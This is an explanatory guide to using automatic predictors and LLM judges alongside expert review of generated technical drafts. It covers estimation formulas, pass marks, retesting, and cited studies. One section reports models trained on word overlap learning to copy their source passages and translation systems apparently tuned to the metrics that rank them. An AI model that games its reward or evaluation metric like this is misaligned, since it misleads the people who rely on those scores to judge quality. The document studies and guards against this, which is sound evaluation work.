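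How much evidence a predictor needs depends on its use. A predictor used to choose a model must agree with experts on average scores and clearly outperform a sentinel metric. One used to decide which drafts experts read first must rank drafts from the same model, because the queue will contain only those. One used to approve drafts that nobody will read must catch serious faults, and ordinary test sets contain very few of them.

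If 5% of a department's drafts have a serious fault, a test set of 200 contains about ten. A predictor that catches all ten could still miss up to 26% of such faults, at 95% confidence. If the department planted faults in 90 more approved texts and the predictor caught all 100 faults, that limit would fall to 3%, but only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. Ten real faults are too few to check that, so the department has to keep adding the faults its experts find to the test.

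## Combining automatic scores with expert review

A predictor that isn't good enough to approve drafts can still save experts' time. A department can combine its scores with a small number of expert ratings to estimate the average quality of thousands of drafts, or use the scores to choose which drafts experts should read. If the predictor scores every draft half a point too high, the department can subtract half a point from the average, but only someone who reads a draft can correct an error the predictor missed in it, such as a missing isolation step.

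### Estimating average quality

Suppose a department has 2,000 generated procedures. Experts rate 100 of them from 1 to 5 and give an average of 3.6. The predictor averages 4.1 on the same 100 and 4.0 on the other 1,900. Its scores alone would make the drafts look like a 4.0, although the experts' ratings show that it scores about half a point too high. The *prediction-powered estimate* corrects for this:

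estimate = predictor's average on unrated drafts + (experts' average − predictor's average on rated drafts)

estimate = 4.0 + (3.6 − 4.1) = 3.5

The result is slightly below the experts' 3.6. The predictor scored the 100 rated drafts a little higher than the rest, which suggests that the experts happened to receive a slightly better batch.

The correction assumes that the 100 drafts are a random sample of the 2,000. If the experts had instead read the 100 drafts with the lowest scores, the correction could be wrong. The lowest scores are partly the result of random error, so the predictor's scores might average 2.5 on those drafts and the experts' scores 2.8. Adding the difference of 0.3 to the other drafts' average would raise the estimate when it should be lowered. The correction would also be misleading if the drafts came from a single product line or had already been used to improve the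 judge's prompt.

With a random sample, even a poor predictor doesn't push the estimate systematically up or down, but it can make the estimate less precise. The formula therefore needs a weight, λ, for the predictor's scores:

estimate = 3.6 + λ × (4.0 − 4.1)

When λ is 1, this gives the 3.5 above, and when λ is 0, it gives the experts' own average. The best weight is

λ = r × (spread of experts' ratings / spread of predictor's scores) / (1 + L/U)

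In this formula, r is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, the spreads are standard deviations, L is the number of rated drafts and U is the number of unrated ones. If r is 0.6 and the spreads are equal, λ is 0.57 and the estimate is 3.54. If the predictor were given full weight (λ = 1) and its correlation were below about 0.53, this estimate would be less precise than one based on the experts' ratings alone.

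Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, work out how many ratings the predictor saves at the best weight:

saving = r² × U / (L + U)

In the example, this is 0.36 × 0.95, or 34%. The 100 ratings give the same precision as about 152 ratings without a predictor. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error falls from 0.20 to 0.16. When there are far more unrated than rated drafts, the share of the experts' work saved is roughly the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 saves about 9%, 0.6 saves 36% and 0.9 saves 81%.

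Disagreement between experts also limits the saving. The ceiling on correlation with the ESA annotators is 0.69, so even a perfect predictor would save only 48% of the ratings. Because the saving depends on the square of the correlation, a metric that tends to give better drafts lower scores can still help. BERTScore's correlation of −0.16 with the experts in PatentScore would save nearly 3%.

### Comparing two models with fewer ratings

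Gao and colleagues mainly want to know whether one system is better than another, so the relevant correlation is between differences in expert ratings and differences in the predictor's scores. If experts rate model A's draft of a procedure above model B's, the predictor helps to the extent that it also scores A's draft higher, and by more when the experts' difference is larger.

The method was tested on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 translation systems and between 1,098 and 1,955 source texts. People had scored every translation, so the true differences between the systems were known. In each of 1,000 draws, the method received human scores for only 20 to 200 texts and automatic scores for 800 more.

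Used alone, the LLM judge GEMBA gave very narrow 95% confidence intervals, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction with the human scores, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on human scores alone. The trained metric MetricX narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU did.

But most of the metrics would have saved little work. Across the six datasets, the average correlation between human and metric score differences for two systems was only 0.17 to 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 saves about 6% of the ratings. The correlation was higher for the scores of one system at a time, at 0.27 to 0.43. This may be because a metric's scores can reflect the difficulty of a source text without reflecting which of two translations is better. A department that wants the average score for a single model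 can therefore expect a larger saving than one choosing between two.

It is still better to have both models draft the same documents. When the two systems translated different texts, the variance of the corrected estimate was on average 11% to 167% higher, depending on the dataset.

Gao and colleagues propose choosing a metric for this purpose by its *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio*, the squared correlation between human and metric differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. A ratio of 0.4 means that the metric saves about 40% of the human ratings without widening the confidence interval. In the Japanese–English data, 500 of 595 pairs of metrics differed significantly on this ratio, compared with 338 on soft pairwise accuracy. The two measures also rank metrics quite differently, because the ratio measures how useful a metric is alongside human ratings, while soft pairwise accuracy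 measures how well it would do without them.

Very small samples need a different significance test. In simulations with 20 rated texts and two equally good systems, the standard test wrongly declared a winner 7–12% of the time instead of 5%. A permutation test kept the error rate at about 5%. It repeatedly swaps the two systems' labels on randomly chosen texts, recalculates the estimate, and counts how often chance produces a lead at least as large as the one observed.

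All of this evidence comes from translation. A technical department can calculate the ratio from its own ratings if the same experts have scored drafts from at least two models.

### Deciding which drafts experts read

An average score doesn't show which procedure has the wrong torque. To find it, a department can set a pass mark, publish the drafts that score above it and send the rest to experts.

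Take an invented batch of 1,000 drafts, 50 of which have a serious fault. Reading a draft takes an expert 15 minutes, and the expert always finds the fault if there is one. The last three columns add the cost of each missed fault to the reading time, with everything expressed in hours of work:

| Pass mark | Drafts read | Reading time | Faults missed | Total if a fault costs 2 h | 10 h | 50 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
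| 60 | 60 | 15 h | 25 | 65 | 265 | 1,265 |
| 70 | 150 | 37.5 h | 12 | 61.5 | 157.5 | 637.5 |
| 80 | 300 | 75 h | 5 | 85 | 125 | 325 |
| 90 | 600 | 150 h | 1 | 152 | 160 | 200 |
| Read everything | 1,000 | 250 h | 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Lowering the pass mark from 80 to 70 saves 37.5 hours of reading but lets seven more faulty drafts through, which is about five hours saved for each extra fault. That is worthwhile if a fault means sending out a two-hour correction, but not if it means recalling a printed manual. The best pass mark is 70 when a fault takes two hours to put right, 80 when it takes ten and 90 when it takes fifty. Reading the last 400 drafts takes 100 hours and finds one fault, so it is worthwhile only if that fault would take more than 100 hours to put right.

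If the predictor outputs a reliable probability that a draft is faulty, an expert should read the draft when that probability is higher than the time needed to read it divided by the time a missed fault would waste. If reading takes 15 minutes and a missed fault wastes ten hours, the expert should read every draft with more than a 2.5% chance of being faulty.

The harm from a fault that could injure someone should not be measured in hours. The pass-or-fail questions about isolation and torque therefore apply to every draft, whatever its score, and the pass mark should be used only to decide who reads the rest of the text.

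With a pass mark of 80, experts receive 90% of the faulty drafts and 27% of the sound ones, which is one point on the predictor's ROC curve. The area under the curve, about 0.89 here, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty draft scores lower than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would give 0.5.

The number of drafts experts must read to find each fault depends on how common faults are, although the curve doesn't. Suppose a better model reduces the number of faulty drafts from 50 to 10 and the curve stays the same. With a pass mark of 80, the experts would read about 275 drafts to find nine faults, or 31 drafts per fault instead of seven. They may also become less attentive when nearly everything they read is sound.

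### A pass mark that survives small changes

Garland and Berger's *Pterodactyl*, their entry in WMT's 2026 evaluation campaign, shows how a small team can build such a filter. They started with six prompting strategies for general-purpose models, dropped prompts that did no better than two trained metrics, CometKiwi and xCOMET, and refined those with the largest area under the ROC curve. Among the finalists that worked over a wide range of thresholds, they chose the cheapest.

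The winner was GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. The prompt asks only for a score, without a list of errors or a justification, and the model scores up to 20 segments per request. Pat-DEVAL, by contrast, depends on written reasoning. Deciding whether a translated paragraph is free of errors may need less analysis than deciding whether a patent description meets a statute. Garland and Berger developed the system on only two language pairs and wrote their paper before the campaign's results were out, so it can't show how well the minimal design did against more expensive ones.

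Their preference for a wide range of workable thresholds also makes sense when the aim is to minimise total hours. Suppose the work takes 130, 125 and 132 hours with predictor A at pass marks of 75, 80 and 85, and 190, 115 and 210 hours with predictor B. Predictor B has the lowest total, at a pass mark of 80. But if next month's drafts score five points higher for a harmless reason, such as a new template, a pass mark of 80 will work as 75 did before, and predictor B will take 60 hours more than predictor A. A good result at just one pass mark can also be due to luck when the test set has only a few faulty drafts.

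Experts also need to read some of the passing drafts to learn what the predictor misses. In the invented batch, 700 drafts score above 80. If experts read 50 of these at random and find no faults, as many as 40 of the 700 could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. After ten such batches without a fault, this upper limit falls to about four faulty drafts per batch. The random checks also supply ratings for the prediction-powered estimate. Ratings of drafts below the pass mark aren't enough on their own, because those drafts aren't a random sample.

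### Tuning a system to its score

The calculations so far assume that nobody has used the predictor to produce the drafts. When a team does, the predictor's scores rise faster than quality. Suppose a model writes ten drafts of each procedure and the team keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores and the experts' ratings are normally distributed and correlate at 0.6, the chosen draft scores about 1.5 standard deviations above average, but experts would rate it only about 0.9 above. Selection still improves the drafts, though the score overstates the improvement by two-thirds.

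*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* cautions that its automatic ranking may favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to select one. Some of these systems pick the translation with the highest predicted quality. Others use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the translation most similar to the other candidates according to a metric. The WMT organisers included LLM judges in the ranking to counter this bias, but some teams had trained their systems with one of those judges as the reward.

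Automatic scores can diverge widely, as they did for translation from English into Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, ranked first and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked eighth. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored higher on all three trained metrics, but both LLM judges rated Gemini higher, with GPT-4.1 giving it 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0. This could be because Shy-hunyuan-MT was tuned to trained metrics, or because LLM judges favour the style of other large models.

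The organisers let human evaluation override the automatic ranking. With 36 teams, however, they had the resources to have humans evaluate only about 18 systems per language pair, and they used the automatic ranking to choose them. A biased metric could therefore still have excluded a good system from human evaluation.

Training a model to raise its score can do more harm than using the score to choose among finished drafts. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied passages and rewarded them for word overlap, an easily computed substitute for what faithfulness judges measure. The models learned to copy the passages. Their average accuracy on a set of biomedical questions fell from 0.51 before training to 0.21, although a judge without a reference answer would rate the copied text as highly faithful. When Nagori tried the obvious remedy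 of adding a penalty for bad formatting to the clean-up of the outputs, the copying rate rose from 0.27 to 0.99.

The same could happen with the pump procedure. A draft with the entire service sheet pasted in has perfect faithfulness and coverage, but a fitter would have to search it for the instructions.

### Meta's attempt to repair the judge

An automatic judge can prefer the wrong text, as Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta showed in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). They removed one section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. When asked which version was better, the judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When they scored the sections against criteria that GPT-5.6 had helped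 to write, the machine-written section won every time.

Those criteria were mostly long lists of the paper's claims, methods and results. They rewarded a section for summarising the whole paper and penalised deliberate omissions. A judge could make the same mistake with a manual by giving points to a bolt-tightening procedure for repeating the whole safety chapter.

Li and colleagues then had a language model revise the instructions for writing the criteria, over seven rounds, so that the experts' originals would score higher. They used eight papers for the revisions and checked the result on five others, where the average score difference (original minus machine version) rose from −4.2 to as much as +2.76. The new criteria reward a section for covering only what belongs in it, selecting what matters and being brief.

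This result is partly built in, because the method searches for criteria that favour the human text. The preference carried over to the five held-out papers, but it would also do so if the rubric only recognised human style. The originals' lead over GPT-5.6 is better evidence that the rubric measures quality, since it was 1.39 for papers classed as high quality and only 0.37 for those classed as low quality.

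The researchers next used the criteria to train Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and repeated the whole process. They produced three sets of criteria in all and trained only on the first two. These are the model's scores on each set, where the human original counts as 10:

| Version of the model | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
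| After training on the first two sets | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round, the model had gained 2.9 points on the first set of criteria, which it was training on, but had lost 3.4 on the second and gained nothing on the third. Scores on the first set alone would have made the training look very successful. Over the whole process, the model gained 3.2 points on the first set and 1.2 on the third, which gives the fairest measure.

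Training can also change features that a rubric doesn't cover. In a similar experiment with stories, the model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. A simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation brought the average down to 20 without lowering the rubric score.

In a small, blind human check, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories. With 16 out of 18, the 95% interval for the true preference runs from about 65% to 99%, so the training probably helped. But all 38 judgements came from the people who had designed the method, and the comparisons were between two versions of one model. The results don't show that readers prefer the original sections to machine-written ones, which the researchers assume when they treat the judges'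 preference as a mistake. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) noted in September, when Meta first published the work on a blog, that nobody outside the company had tested the method.

A department can still use this idea by generating drafts to compare with its approved procedures. If its judge rates the drafts higher, the department can read the explanations it generates. Experts should first confirm, without knowing the origin of each text, that the approved version is better.

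### When to test again

A successful test applies to one judge, one generator and one type of document. When any of them changes, the department has to repeat part of it:

| What changes | What to do before relying on the scores again |
|---|---|
| The judge or its prompt | Rescore drafts that experts have already rated, repeat the control tests and set a new pass mark |
| The model that writes the drafts, or its prompt | Have experts rate 50 to 100 random drafts from the new version, including some above the pass mark |
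| The document type or the intended readers | Write a new checklist, collect new ratings and have experts read every draft until the judge passes |
| The team starts selecting or training on the score | Have experts rate the selected drafts, and score them with a second judge that played no part in the selection |
| Nothing that anyone knows of | Rescore a fixed set of drafts every month and have experts rate 50 random new ones every quarter |

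A new judge is the easiest change to test, because the old expert ratings remain valid. The test is necessary even when the new judge is a stronger model, since judges have different biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared five models and found that Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A department that set its pass mark with one of these models would have approved different drafts after switching to another. It should test the judge it chooses on rated drafts that it did not use to make the choice.

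Testing a new generator takes more work because experts must rate its output, as the old ratings describe another model's errors. Epoch AI's hand grading of two models that tie on its index showed that a better benchmark score can't replace these new ratings. If the department has at least three experts, it can also use the ratings for the alternative annotator test.

When a team trains on the score, a single test isn't enough. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, describe a cycle for tasks where experts can judge only a few outputs. They train a model against a substitute for the experts' judgement and stop when its score no longer reflects real improvement. They then collect new expert feedback, update the substitute and start again.

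The quarterly ratings show whether the correction to the average still holds. In the first example, the predictor scored drafts 0.5 points too high. Suppose 50 new ratings show an excess of 0.9. With a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1 for both sets of scores, the standard error of the change is about 0.15, so a shift of 0.4 is unlikely to be due to chance. The department should then use the new correction for its averages and go back to reading every draft until it has found the cause and reset the pass mark. It should respond the same way if a draft that scored above the pass mark has a serious fault, without waiting for the end of the quarter.
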